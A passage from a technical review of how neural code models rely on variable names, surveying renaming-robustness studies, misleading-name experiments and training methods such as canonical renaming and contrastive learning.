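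These figures sound worse than they are, because most of the changes were from one wrong answer to another. Here is what happened with the most accurate model, a code2seq network with the largest training set:

| Effect of renaming one variable | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Right answer stayed right | 14.5% |
| Right answer became wrong | 4.7% |
| Wrong answer became right | 2.3% |
| Wrong answer became a different wrong answer | 40.0% |
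| Wrong answer stayed the same | 38.4% |

The prediction changed in 47% of cases, but only about a quarter of the right answers became wrong. Variable names are also reasonable evidence when the task is to name a method, since a name like `other` is typical in a method that compares two objects. It's a sign of trouble that one name can outweigh everything else in the method, but the ideal model for this task wouldn't ignore names completely.

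By 2023 researchers had turned to large language models. A Python program can swap two names with a line such as `len, print = print, len`. After that line, `len` prints and `print` returns a length, so a reader has to set aside the usual meanings of both names. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) reported that language models did not recognise such swaps and that larger models did worse, presumably because they had learned the usual meanings more firmly. Handling a swap differs from coping with alpha-renaming because the model has to detect an explicit instruction in the program and apply it.

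*HEJ-Robust* (Rabbi and Yang, 2026), a more recent study of older models, found that the effect of renaming can depend heavily on which name changes. It tested how well five models from the PLBART and CodeT5 families repaired faulty Java programs after another model had replaced one name in each program with a plausible alternative, such as `temp` with `count`. When the name belonged to a local variable, the number of successful repairs fell by half or slightly more in all five models. CodeT5-base went from fixing 24.8% of the bugs within ten attempts to fixing 12.3%. Renaming a parameter or the method changed success by about 8% or less.

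Rabbi and Yang think the models used the names of local variables to locate the bug. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why parameter names mattered so little, and the two tests didn't use identical sets of bugs. The results also show why repaired programs need to be run, not just compared with a reference solution. When the success rate halved, CodeBLEU, which measures how closely a repair resembles the reference, hardly moved (from 82.0 to 81.6 for CodeT5-base).

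### Recent models predicting what code returns

Two studies tested language models from late 2025 on predicting program output, a task in which names should make no difference. Their results conflict for one of the best models.

In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) rewrote programs in five ways that leave the output unchanged. They renamed variables to random strings, flipped comparisons (`n % 2 == 0` became `0 == n % 2`), swapped the two branches of if-statements, turned `for` loops into `while` loops, and moved the last one or two iterations of a loop to after the loop.

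One example is a function that starts with the set `arr = {1}`, adds numbers until the set has `n` members, then returns the sum. For n = 1 the set is already big enough, so the answer is 1. The model SemCoder got this right on its first try. Another model, Qwen2.5-Coder, first answered 3 because it ran the loop one time too many, but corrected itself when told it was wrong. After `arr` was renamed `eAJMfVcq`, neither model could solve the problem.

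Orvalho and Kwiatkowska tested nine models on two sets of programs and found that renaming consistently changed the answers substantially. Moving iterations out of the loop did the most harm. Performance fell by up to 70%, depending on the model and the rewrite. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 were nearly perfect on the original programs but were among the models whose performance fell furthest. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska warn that these two models may have been trained on the test programs, which came out before they did.

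Spiess and colleagues tested 14 models on CRUXEval, a public set of short Python functions with inputs and outputs that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also used. All 14 did worse after renaming, but mostly not by much. The 11 open models lost between 1 and 7 percentage points. The average loss was 4.3 points, or 2.8 without GPT-5.2, which was in a class of its own. These are the results for the three commercial models, including some tests where the names stayed the same:

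| Test | GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original programs | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Variables renamed | 93.9% | 75.8% | 98.4% |
| Code restructured | 87.9% | 76.4% | 95.8% |
| New inputs, same programs | 96.6% | 79.6% | 99.4% |
| Original programs and inputs, longer instructions | 97.1% | 76.2% | 99.4% |

The last two rows cover only the 684 programs for which the researchers could generate ten new inputs. The three models scored 96.8%, 99.1% and 99.1% on the original inputs for those programs.

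The other rows make it hard to believe that GPT-5.2 relies heavily on names, although the first two rows alone suggest that it does and that Gemini 3 Pro hardly relies on them at all. GPT-5.2 lost 23 points when Spiess and colleagues restructured the code but kept the names, and almost 20 when they changed only the inputs they asked about. If names were the problem, changing the inputs should not have lowered its score.

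Spiess and colleagues had noticed that GPT-5.2 rarely predicted when a program would crash, so they wrote a longer prompt that mentioned errors and asked the model to keep track of data types. GPT-5.2 became much better at predicting crashes, but its score on the original programs, which don't crash, fell from 99.1% to 76.2%. With this prompt, it scored about the same on the new inputs (76.0%) as on the original ones.

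GPT-5.2 scored 99% in one condition and between 76% and 80% in all the others. Perhaps it had seen these test items in training and recalled the answers when the program, input and instructions all looked familiar. Any change, including a change of names, would then force it to work out the answer. Memorisation alone doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 was so much worse at this than the smaller GPT-5 Nano, which scored 97% on the new inputs. One possible reason is that Spiess and colleagues used each model's default settings, which may have given GPT-5.2 little or no step-by-step reasoning. The original prompt also told models to write only the answer.

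Both explanations are guesses, since the study didn't test for memorisation or vary the amount of reasoning. Spiess and colleagues suspect instead that GPT-5 Nano is a compressed version of a larger model and that the compression made it less prone to overfitting. Running GPT-5.2 again with more reasoning, and on newly written programs, would help to show which explanation is right. For now, its fall from 99% to 76% is weak evidence that it relied on names.

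The result for Gemini 3 Pro is more informative. It lost less than one point after renaming, which could be chance, and it got all the inputs right for 97% of the programs, compared with 56% for GPT-5.2. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, however, reported large drops for Gemini 3. Their random strings may be harder to handle than the familiar names Spiess and colleagues used, and the prompts were also different. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that neither larger models nor training on more code will fix the problem, but at least one large model seems to have nearly overcome it on short functions with ordinary names.

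### Misleading names and human readers

People also find code harder to follow when the names are bad, so it's useful to know how models compare with them. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave language models the same 20 short Python and JavaScript functions that an earlier study had given to 50 computer science students. The task was again to predict the output. One version of each function had uninformative names, and another had names that suggested the wrong thing. The table shows the two strongest models and the students, grouped by experience:

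| Reader | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| Students, beginners | 34.2% | 26.7% | 26.3% |
| Students, intermediate | 45.1% | 43.1% | 37.5% |
| Students, most experienced | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |

Both models did well without helpful names but lost 10 to 12 points when the names were misleading. They could evidently work from the structure of the code, but sometimes still relied on the names when the two conflicted. A test with neutral names would have missed this weakness in both models. Most of the DeepSeek model's loss was in JavaScript, where accuracy fell from 58% to 38%. In Python it fell from 70% to 65%.

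The most experienced students did better with misleading names than with the original ones, and none of the models showed this pattern. Le and colleagues take this as a sign that experts rely less on names and reason about the structure of the code. That seems plausible, because an obviously wrong name might prompt an experienced reader to trace the code line by line. But the published percentages fit 17 right answers out of 42 with the original names and 15 out of 27 with the misleading ones, and with samples this small the difference could easily be chance. The "experts" were also all undergraduates.

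The models trained to reason step by step tended to fail on the same functions the students found hard, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.47. The other models showed almost no such correlation.

Le and colleagues also tested whether misleading names make models confidently wrong, as code2vec was about `ttypes`. They used a separate set of 50 problems and measured confidence by the probability each model assigned to its own words. Compared with uninformative names, misleading ones raised the confidence of wrong answers on 24 problems and lowered it on 26, so a model's confidence is a poor sign of whether a name has misled it. The models in this study were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and all date from 2025 or earlier.

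## Tasks in which names carry useful information

Names should make no difference to predicting what a function returns, but many other tasks aren't like that. Someone who asks what a function is for wants to know what its author intended, and sometimes only the names reveal it. These two functions are alpha-equivalent:

```python
def f(width, height):
    return width * height

def f(price, quantity):
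    return price * quantity
```

The first function computes the area of a rectangle and the second the cost of an order. A renaming-invariant model must describe both the same way. It can describe them as multiplying two numbers, which is true but not very helpful, or as computing an area, which is wrong for the second. More training can't fix this, because the functions differ only in the names they use, which the model ignores.

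A model that ignores names ignores most of the text of a program, since identifiers make up almost 70% of the characters in code, according to *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017). *NatGen* (2022) describes code as having a formal channel for the computer and a natural channel, made up of names and comments, that people use to understand and discuss programs. Researchers generally agree that meaningful names help human readers, as *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024) notes.

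Some bugs also show up mainly through names. The JavaScript function `setTimeout` expects a function first and a delay second, but *DeepBugs* (Pradel and Sen, 2018) reports the call `setTimeout(delay, fn)` in a widely used library. A person can see this mistake at once, but wouldn't see it if the call were `setTimeout(var0, var1)`. Pradel and Sen point out that most bug-finding tools ignore names and would give the same results if every name were meaningless. Because these tools are renaming-invariant, they miss bugs like this one.

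Pradel and Sen trained networks to find such bugs from names. They assumed that most published code is correct, made faulty copies by, for example, swapping the arguments of a call, and trained a network to tell the two apart. Names with similar meanings, such as `length` and `count`, had similar embeddings. They inspected 150 warnings about code outside the training set, and 102 pointed to real problems. SwapD, the checker introduced in *Out of Sight, Out of Place* (2020), also uses names. It found a call to the C function `kill` with the process number and the signal in the wrong order, which a compiler would not report because both are integers.

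A bug detector should be invariant to renaming only for bugs that depend on what the program does, such as crashes. Other bugs are mismatches between what the programmer wrote and what they intended, and names are some of the best evidence of that intent.

### Missing names and false names

Even when names are useful, a model should not rely on a name that the code contradicts. Testing a model with both anonymous and misleading names distinguishes this fault from the loss of a useful clue. If the model answers correctly with anonymous names but incorrectly with misleading ones, the code contained enough evidence and the misleading names caused the error. If it also fails with anonymous names, the original names may have been the only clue.

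Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests called Face/Off that makes this comparison. They gave models each program with its original names and with three kinds of replacement:

- similar names, chosen for their closeness in meaning to the originals;
- anonymous names such as `func0` and `var0`;
- misleading names, taken from another program picked at random (the *donor*).

The renaming changed only names defined in the program itself, so even the misleading versions kept some accurate clues in the names of outside functions.

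The study tested models on four tasks: judging whether a description matched a program, searching for the program that fitted a description, summarising a program in one sentence, and completing a function from its first lines. The study is from September 2026, but its large language models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2) all date from 2024 or earlier, so the effect sizes may not hold for current models.

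These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, except for search, which used OpenAI's Text-embedding-3:

| Task and measure | Original | Similar | Anonymous | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, accuracy | 88.26% | 84.65% | 79.73% | 67.89% |
| Search, mean reciprocal rank | 91.48 | 78.13 | 72.15 | 47.21 |
| Summary, overlap with a human one | 17.81 | 15.33 | 14.44 | 13.73 |
| Completion, share that pass the tests | 88.19% | 76.38% | 83.85% | 73.22% |

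Mean reciprocal rank is 100 if the right program always comes first in the search results and 50 if it always comes second.

In the matching task, GPT-4o-mini almost never accepted a wrong description, whatever the names, but it rejected more correct ones when the names were changed. It accepted 77% of correct descriptions with the original names, 59% with anonymous names and 39% with misleading names.

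Shen and colleagues then changed the question. They showed each model two descriptions, the true one and the donor's, and asked which fitted the code:

| Model | Original | Anonymous | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |

GPT-4o-mini chose the correct description exactly as often with anonymous names as with the originals. Its fall from 88.26% to 79.73% on the yes-or-no question therefore probably reflects, at least in part, more caution about accepting a description rather than an inability to work out roughly what the code did. Misleading names, unlike anonymous ones, made its choices worse. It picked the donor's description almost a quarter of the time, even though the code contained enough information for it to choose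 correctly. In other Face/Off tests, different prompts and extra training reduced the effect of misleading names but did not remove it.

Shen and colleagues didn't give people the same test, so we don't know how often a careful programmer would make this mistake. Some of the programs also call outside functions whose code the model can't see, which makes names more important. But this can't explain much of the drop, since three of the four models handled the same programs almost perfectly without the names.

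Anonymous names did little harm in code completion, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 improved from 86.22% to 89.37%. Misleading names cut the four models' success rates by 17% to 34% in relative terms. In one example, a function called `mean_absolute_deviation` began by computing the mean of a list. GPT-3.5-turbo completed it correctly with both original and anonymous names. When the function was renamed `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code that counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference.

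This is less clearly a fault. The first lines of a function often leave open what the rest should do, and a programmer who types `even_odd_count` probably wants a count. The answer failed the tests because they were based on the original program's behaviour, but it may have been a reasonable guess at what the user wanted.

**Summaries.** Summaries are scored by how much their wording overlaps with a human-written description. Names often contain the same words as the description, so removing them lowers the score even if the model understands the program equally well. The measure is also crude. Shuffling all the tokens of each program into random order reduced GPT-3.5-turbo's score from 18.75 to 15.04, no worse than its 14.97 for intact code with anonymous names. Its summaries of programs with misleading names are more informative. They were closer to the description of the program the names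 came from than to a random description, but closest to the correct one.

When Shen and colleagues replaced one name per program, code summaries suffered most if they replaced the function's name, less if they replaced a parameter's, and least if they replaced a local variable's. Rabbi and Yang found that the names of local variables mattered most for repairing bugs. Both results make sense, because a function's name usually describes its overall purpose, while bugs tend to be in the details of the code.

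In search tasks, information about structure seems to help a little. GraphCodeBERT has the same architecture as CodeBERT but also receives information about where each variable's value comes from. With anonymous names, its search score fell from 94.0 to 79.8, while CodeBERT's fell from 93.1 to 72.8. With misleading names, GraphCodeBERT still lost about half its score, falling to 45.8, while CodeBERT fell to 37.1.

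Some evidence suggests that newer models still rely on false names. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, reports that the model kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed deliberately obscured code. These names can mislead the next reader, though keeping them doesn't show that the model misunderstood the program.

### When the code settles the answer

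Knowing what the code's author intended can help in all four Face/Off tasks. Shen and colleagues therefore added a control task that didn't require the name, which was to work out a variable's type, such as number, string or list. They chose 317 variables, from 217 Python projects, whose types could be worked out from nearby code. For example, after the line `count = ["a", "b"]`, `count` holds a list, although its name suggests a number.

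They removed type annotations and comments, then changed only the name of the variable in question. The misleading names were real variable names that usually go with a different type.

| Name of the variable | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| Anonymous | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| Misleading | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

Renaming changed accuracy by −3.2 to +2.2 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini did best with misleading names.

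So when clear evidence is nearby, these models mostly use it rather than relying on names alone. This also makes it less likely that the losses in the other tasks came only from renamed code being unfamiliar to the models.

But false names can do harm even when the code determines the answer. The code determines what a function returns, yet misleading names still hurt the two strongest models that Le and colleagues tested on predicting return values. One likely reason for the difference is that a single line often reveals a variable's type, while working out a return value can take many steps. The type test also changed only one name per program, leaving the others truthful, and most of its variables had simple types.

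### Application code and contest code

How much a summary depends on names also varies with the kind of program. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, asked four models to summarise programs from two collections. ClassEval contains Python classes of the kind found in applications, and LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming contest problems. GPT-4o graded the summaries, with these results on a scale from 0 to 100:

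| Model | ClassEval, original | ClassEval, renamed | LiveCodeBench, original | LiveCodeBench, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

The ClassEval scores are for summaries of whole classes. Summaries of single methods suffered less, losing between 4 and 21 points.

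Even before renaming, variable names in contest programs carry little information. The median name had about two characters in LiveCodeBench, which consists of contest problems, and about eight in ClassEval. Contest solutions also tend to use recognisable algorithms. For example, one solution makes a string into a palindrome by replacing each character and its mirror image with whichever comes earlier in the alphabet. The models identified the result as a palindrome whatever the variables were called.

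One of the ClassEval programs is a Minesweeper game. When the code contained names such as `MinesweeperGame` and `check_won`, GPT-4o identified the game and explained how it worked. After the names were changed, it described line by line how the code updated a grid and never mentioned Minesweeper.

A person who knows Minesweeper might well recognise the game from a grid in which each cell counts the mines around it, so the information GPT-4o failed to find may still have been there. Judging by the table, GPT-4o probably missed a lot of such information in general. It lost almost 29 points on the same classes on which DeepSeek V3 lost 11, so well over half of its loss was avoidable. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o also judged the summaries, including its own.

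Le, Pham and colleagues also had the models predict the output of 37 complex programs from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench. Names should not matter in this task, but renaming usually lowered accuracy. Names that looked almost identical to one another did the most harm, lowering accuracy by an average of 14 points on LiveCodeBench and 9 on ClassEval, compared with 3 and 4 for misleading names. This seems to reflect difficulty telling the variables apart more than confusion about what they mean.

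Familiar names can also help a model recall an answer it has memorised. To test this, the researchers changed the programs' inputs and counted how often a model still gave the output for the old input. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gave the old output 13 times with the original names, 5 times with the near-identical ones and twice with misleading ones. For Llama 4 Maverick the counts were 9, 5 and 3. Recalling a memorised answer can raise a model's score on a familiar test but has little other use. The result also makes memorisation a more plausible explanation for GPT-5.2's strange scores on CRUXEval, though it concerns other models and programs.

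### Searching for code by its purpose

A code search engine matches a request in ordinary language to a program, so names are an obvious thing to use. In *CLARC*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much search depends on names, using 1,245 pairs, each a request and a C or C++ function from a real project. Language models wrote the requests and were told to describe each function's purpose without using its identifiers. This prevents a search engine from succeeding just by finding the same identifier in both texts.

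The table shows how often two commercial systems ranked the right function first:

| Kind of function | System | Original | Neutral names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the standard library | Voyage-code-3 | 81% | 76% | 73% |
| | OpenAI | 72% | 60% | 49% |
| Uses the project's own data types | Voyage-code-3 | 86% | 68% | 57% |
| | OpenAI | 72% | 25% | 19% |
| Calls the project's own functions | Voyage-code-3 | 74% | 48% | 50% |
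| | OpenAI | 66% | 20% | 20% |

Wang and colleagues are partly right to conclude that these systems rely heavily on surface features instead of what the code does. Voyage-code-3 did much better than OpenAI's system on the same renamed code, so OpenAI's system must have missed usable evidence. But renaming hurt both systems far more on code that depended on the rest of its project, where names often provide information missing from the code shown.

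One of the example functions sorts strings and calls another function, `scmp`, to compare them. A reader can guess what `scmp` does from its name, but would need to see its definition if it were renamed `func_b`. *CLARC* tested this by presenting such functions both with and without the definitions of the functions they call. Under neutral naming, Voyage-code-3's ranking score fell from 89 to 64 when the definitions were included, and from 67 to 28 when they were separate. Without the definitions, no system could recover everything the names had conveyed. The models that wrote the requests had also seen the original names, so some requests probably mention purposes that can't be worked out from the renamed code.

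Wang and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained CodeT5+, a small and older model, further on code with neutral names. For functions that use only the standard library, its mean reciprocal rank rose from 59 to 74 with original names and from 40 to 73 with neutral ones, so the gap nearly disappeared. For functions with their own data types, it rose from 47 to 61 with original names and from 16 to 39 with neutral ones, which still left a large gap. Perhaps the model had learned to use the code's structure, and the remaining gap was mostly due to information lost with the original names. The same training didn't help OASIS, a stronger model, and made it worse on functions with their own data types.

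### What models represent about a variable

All these tests measure only answers. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the internal vectors of five open models, with between 2 and 12 billion parameters, contain information about how a variable is used. The study used a list of eleven *variable roles* from research on how people understand programs. For instance, a "gatherer" accumulates values, like the running sum, a "stepper" moves through a predictable sequence, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value so far.

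The researchers wrote rules that automatically assign roles to variables and applied them to 126,926 files. In a check of 660 variables, a person agreed with about 86% of the roles the rules assigned, but the rules missed about a third of the roles the person found.

They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a variable's role from the model's internal vectors. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a variable with the role above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored about 0.91.

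Names can't explain most of the probes' score. On a smaller set of examples, Vasson and colleagues replaced the variable's name with a neutral one everywhere it appeared. The probes' score fell by only 0.006 to 0.017, to about 0.88. The score of a classifier given only the name fell from 0.60 to 0.49, no better than chance.

The opposite test keeps a variable's name and changes how the code uses it. For example, if `total = total + price` becomes `total = price`, `total` no longer accumulates a sum. Across 1,698 pairs of this general kind, the probes ranked the original above the edited version 81% to 88% of the time. A classifier based on the text of the code reached 75%, and one based on the name performed at chance.

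However, with the cut-off chosen earlier, the probes still assigned the old role to about 70% of the edited variables. The internal vectors do respond to how a variable is used, but much of the evidence that it was a gatherer or a stepper remains after the edit. That evidence could include its name, the other names and the surrounding code.

The probes' accuracy also depends on where in the text they are applied. These models process text from left to right, so at the first `total` in `total = total + price`, a model hasn't yet processed the addition. Probes at that point were barely better than chance at telling the original from the edited version. At the end of the statement, they succeeded 79% to 92% of the time.

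A model doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can read from it. When the researchers removed directions associated with roles from three of the models, the roles in the code those models wrote often changed, but the programs usually failed their tests. Role changes that left a working program were not clearly more common than when the researchers removed random directions. They also tried only neutral names, so it is unknown whether calling a running sum `best` would make its internal vector look like that of a most-wanted holder.

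## Changing the training data so that names tell less

Neural networks use variable names as shortcuts because the names predict the right answers in the training data. One remedy is to change the data, not the network's architecture, so that the names no longer predict the answers.

### Random renaming

In *random renaming*, the training software draws a new alpha-renaming each time it uses an example and applies it to both the input and the answer. The formula a ∧ ¬b with the answer `a1b0` might appear as d ∧ ¬a with `d1a0` the first time and as b ∧ ¬e with `b1e0` the next. If ℓ(M(x), y) is the ordinary loss on one example, the new loss is

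L(M) = average of ℓ(M(f(x)), f(y)) over all examples (x, y) and all renamings f

For a yes-or-no question, f(y) = y, so only the input changes. Averaging over all renamings would take too long, so training samples one renaming at a time.

In the earlier example, a network decides whether a variable holds a running sum. After random renaming, the name indicates the right answer only half the time, so the best weight for the name falls from 2.94 to ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, and the network must use structure alone. This lowers its accuracy on code with ordinary names by 5 points, because the renaming removed real evidence along with the shortcut.

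In general, no model can do better on the new loss L than the best equivariant model. From any model M, we can build a second model that applies M to every renaming of the input, undoes the renaming in each prediction and averages the predicted probabilities. This second model is exactly equivariant. With cross-entropy, the loss of the averaged probabilities is never higher than the average of the separate losses, so the second model does at least as well on L as M does.

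But training may not produce that model. One problem can have thousands of variants, and training samples only some of them. The average loss can also be low even if the model fails on rare variants. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 99%, except under one renaming in 1,000, where it gives 1%. That exception raises the average loss by less than 0.005.

Random renaming also doesn't help with names outside the pool it draws from, since their rows in the embedding table stay untrained. Işık and colleagues want a model that can accept additional interchangeable tokens after training, which this method can't provide. A larger pool helps only partly. If problems have three propositions each and the names come from a pool of ten, all ten rows get trained, but the network never has to distinguish four propositions in the same problem.

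### Canonical renaming

Another approach is to make all the variants identical before the network reads them. A simple program can rename the variables `var0`, `var1` and so on, in order of first occurrence. In the running-sum function, `prices` becomes `var0`, `total` `var1` and `price` `var2`. The version with misleading names, which began `def f(total)`, turns into the same text.

If the answer contains names, the program translates them back to the original names. For c ∧ ¬d, the network receives var0 ∧ ¬var1, and its output assigns true to var0 and false to var1. The program then returns `c1d0`.

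Numbering names by order of first appearance makes any deterministic network M exactly equivariant to renaming, even if M is untrained. If κ is the map that numbers the names in an input x, the whole system computes κ⁻¹(M(κ(x))). A renaming f doesn't change the order in which names first appear, so f(x) has the same numbered form as x, and M gives the same output. Each number now translates back to the new name, so the result is f(κ⁻¹(M(κ(x)))), the original answer renamed by f. This also works for names that never occurred in training, since M never receives the names.

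**De Bruijn indices** remove the names of bound variables. They replace each occurrence of a variable with a number, which is 1 if the nearest enclosing binder binds it, 2 if the next one out does, and so on. In λx.x(λy.xy), the first x has only λx around it, so it becomes 1. Inside the inner function, the nearest binder is λy, so y becomes 1 and x becomes 2. The result is λ.1(λ.2 1), which is also the result for λa.a(λb.ab).

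In *A Neural Lambda Calculus*, Flach and Lamb (2023) trained transformers to carry out computations in the lambda calculus and chose this notation as an alternative to ordinary names. They write 0 for every free variable, so yz and yy look the same if y and z are both free.

With de Bruijn indices, the network has to learn how a variable's number depends on its position. The variable x above is 1 in one place and 2 in another, and a computation can change a variable's number by moving it. For example, λz.(λx.λy.x)z becomes λz.λy.z after one step. In de Bruijn notation, λ.(λ.λ.2)1 becomes λ.λ.2. The network has to change z from 1 to 2 because z has moved inside another binder, whereas with names it could have copied z unchanged.

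### Why numbering the names doesn't settle the matter

Canonical renaming is exact and takes little computation, but there can still be a need for a special architecture, because the network has a separate embedding for each number and can treat `var0` and `var1` quite differently.

One consequence is that harmless changes other than renaming can alter every number. Here is a formula before and after swapping its two clauses, which doesn't change its meaning:

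| Original | Numbered |
|---|---|
| (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬b ∨ c) | (var0 ∨ var1) ∧ (¬var1 ∨ var2) |
| (¬b ∨ c) ∧ (a ∨ b) | (¬var0 ∨ var1) ∧ (var2 ∨ var0) |

All three variables have new numbers. With the original names, each clause would have looked the same. Adding a line such as `log = []` at the top of a function also shifts the number of every local variable after it. A numbering that didn't depend on the order of clauses would avoid this, but finding one is at least as hard as deciding whether two graphs have the same shape, because one can write any graph as a formula with a clause (u ∨ v) for each edge.

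The network can also learn shortcuts tied to particular numbers. In a Python function, `var0` is usually the first parameter, so its embedding can encode what first parameters tend to be. If the first proposition in the training formulae is usually true, the network can learn to set `var0` to true. These shortcuts don't violate equivariance, but they can fail when the order of the text changes.

Canonical renaming gives the embeddings of high-numbered names too little training. Every program with a variable contains `var0`, but only programs with more than 30 variables contain `var30`. If no training program has more than 40 variables, the embedding of `var40` keeps its random starting value. So canonical renaming can handle any number of new names, but not a program with more variables than any in the training data.

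When the software draws the replacement numbers at random from a fixed pool, the model trains on all of them about equally and avoids learning most of the habits tied to particular numbers. If the software also does this when the model is in use, the original names still can't influence the answer. But the same program can get different numbers each time, and this may change the model's answer.

Giving every variable the *same* placeholder avoids all these problems but, like a shared embedding, makes different variables look identical. *Premise Selection for Theorem Proving by Deep Graph Embedding* (2017) tested models that choose which known facts will help to prove a statement. One model was given formulae as trees, with every variable renamed to VAR. It was invariant to renaming but performed poorly. Another model was given the original names and learned to exploit them, but failed to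 generalise when the researchers shuffled the names.

### Placeholders for rare names

Large collections of code contain millions of different identifiers, most of which occur only a few times. Models that treat each identifier as one token can't learn useful embeddings for all of them. A common solution was to keep the most frequent names and replace the rest with a single token, UNK, for "unknown".

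Chirkova and Troshin (2020), in *A Simple Approach for Handling Out-of-Vocabulary Identifiers in Deep Learning*, kept the frequent names but gave each rare name in a program its own placeholder. This can matter a lot for finding bugs. Consider the faulty line

`with open(myfnm) as myfp: data = myfnm.read()`

which should end in `myfp.read()`. With UNK, the file's name and the open file look identical, so the bug is invisible. With placeholders, the line reads `with open(VAR1) as VAR2: data = VAR1.read()`, and the model can see that the wrong one is being read.

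They trained transformers to find such misused variables and point to the right replacement. The table shows how often the models got both right, using the best vocabulary size for each method that keeps frequent names:

| Treatment of names | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| Rare names become UNK | 81.4% | 76.3% |
| Rare names numbered by first occurrence | 87.7% | 83.1% |
| Rare names get random numbers | 86.9% | 82.8% |
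| All names numbered by first occurrence | 81.9% | 78.8% |

Even removing every name did slightly better than keeping 50,000 names and merging the rest. Keeping the frequent names and replacing the others with numbered placeholders did better still, so the models benefited from familiar names. Adding more names to the standard model's vocabulary eventually made it worse. A rare name's embedding is updated only a few times in training, compared with thousands of times for a placeholder's.

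Numbering names by first occurrence did about as well as using random numbers, or slightly better, so any habits the models learned about low numbers did no visible harm here. However, the test programs came from the same kind of source as the training programs, so any such habits would have held in both. If artificial bugs are inserted after the names are numbered, a number out of sequence can also reveal the bug, so Chirkova and Troshin inserted theirs before numbering.

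A companion study, *Empirical Study of Transformers for Source Code* (Chirkova and Troshin, 2020), replaced all user-defined names with random placeholders. Models trained this way beat models trained with names at completing Python code and at finding misused variables in JavaScript. But about a quarter of the values in the version with names had become UNK, the token for unknown words, so the result doesn't show that names are useless in those tasks. In one example, the model with placeholders correctly predicted the misspelled variable `argmnents`, which the other model had no token for. Placeholders were much worse for predicting a function's name, and the model often predicted general words such as "get".

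Replacing rare names with placeholders helps with unfamiliar names but not with misleading ones. Common names such as `total` and `count` remain unchanged, so the model can still rely on them too much.

### Contrastive training

Contrastive training leaves the names in place but teaches the network to give a program and its renamed copy similar internal vectors. A common form of the loss for one program is

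−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the vectors of the program and its renamed copy, each s⁻ is the similarity to the vector of a different program, and τ is a constant that sets how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss falls as the copy's vector gets closer to the program's and the other vectors get further away. Without the other programs in the loss, the network could minimise it by giving every program the same vector.

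Jain and colleagues trained an early model of this kind on JavaScript, using several rewrites that preserve meaning (described in Roziere, Lachaux and colleagues, 2021, *DOBF*). It outperformed earlier methods of *pre-training*, the general training a model gets before anyone adapts it to a task. But Paul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ObscuraCoder*, argue that a shortage of varied pairs of equivalent programs has limited contrastive training. Renamed pairs are easy to make, so the shortage is presumably of pairs that differ in more than their names.

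Contrastive training, like random renaming, encourages invariance but does not guarantee it, because the two vectors only need to be close. It also discourages the network from using names in tasks where they are useful, such as code search.

### Training models to restore missing names

A model can also learn from structure by recovering names that have been removed. DOBF pre-trains a model this way. It replaces names with tokens such as `FUNC_0` and `VAR_0`, and the model learns to produce a list of the originals.

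The usual method at the time, *masked language modelling*, hid random tokens and trained the model to fill them in. This is often too easy in code, because many of the hidden tokens are brackets or keywords, and the model can often copy a hidden variable name from elsewhere in the code. DOBF replaces every occurrence of a name, so the model cannot copy it. In a function that searches a graph, for example, the model can predict the name `queue` because the code removes items from the front with `.pop(0)`. If the code instead uses `.pop()`, which removes them from the end, the model predicts `stack`.

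The best model recovered 49.7% of names exactly when every name was hidden. Roziere and colleagues then took a DOBF model that had started with masked language modelling and adapted it to other tasks. Compared with masked language modelling alone, it raised the mean reciprocal rank in code search from 0.308 to 0.383, and the share of correct translations from Java to Python from 35.6% to 40.0%. Summaries of code barely improved. Without the initial masked language modelling, DOBF scored only 0.272 in code search.

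Training a model to restore names doesn't stop misleading names from affecting its predictions. The DOBF model named a depth-first search function `bfs`, for breadth-first search, when one of its variables was called `queue`, even though depth-first search uses a stack. Its training had taught it to connect structure with names, but it could still use the remaining names as evidence.

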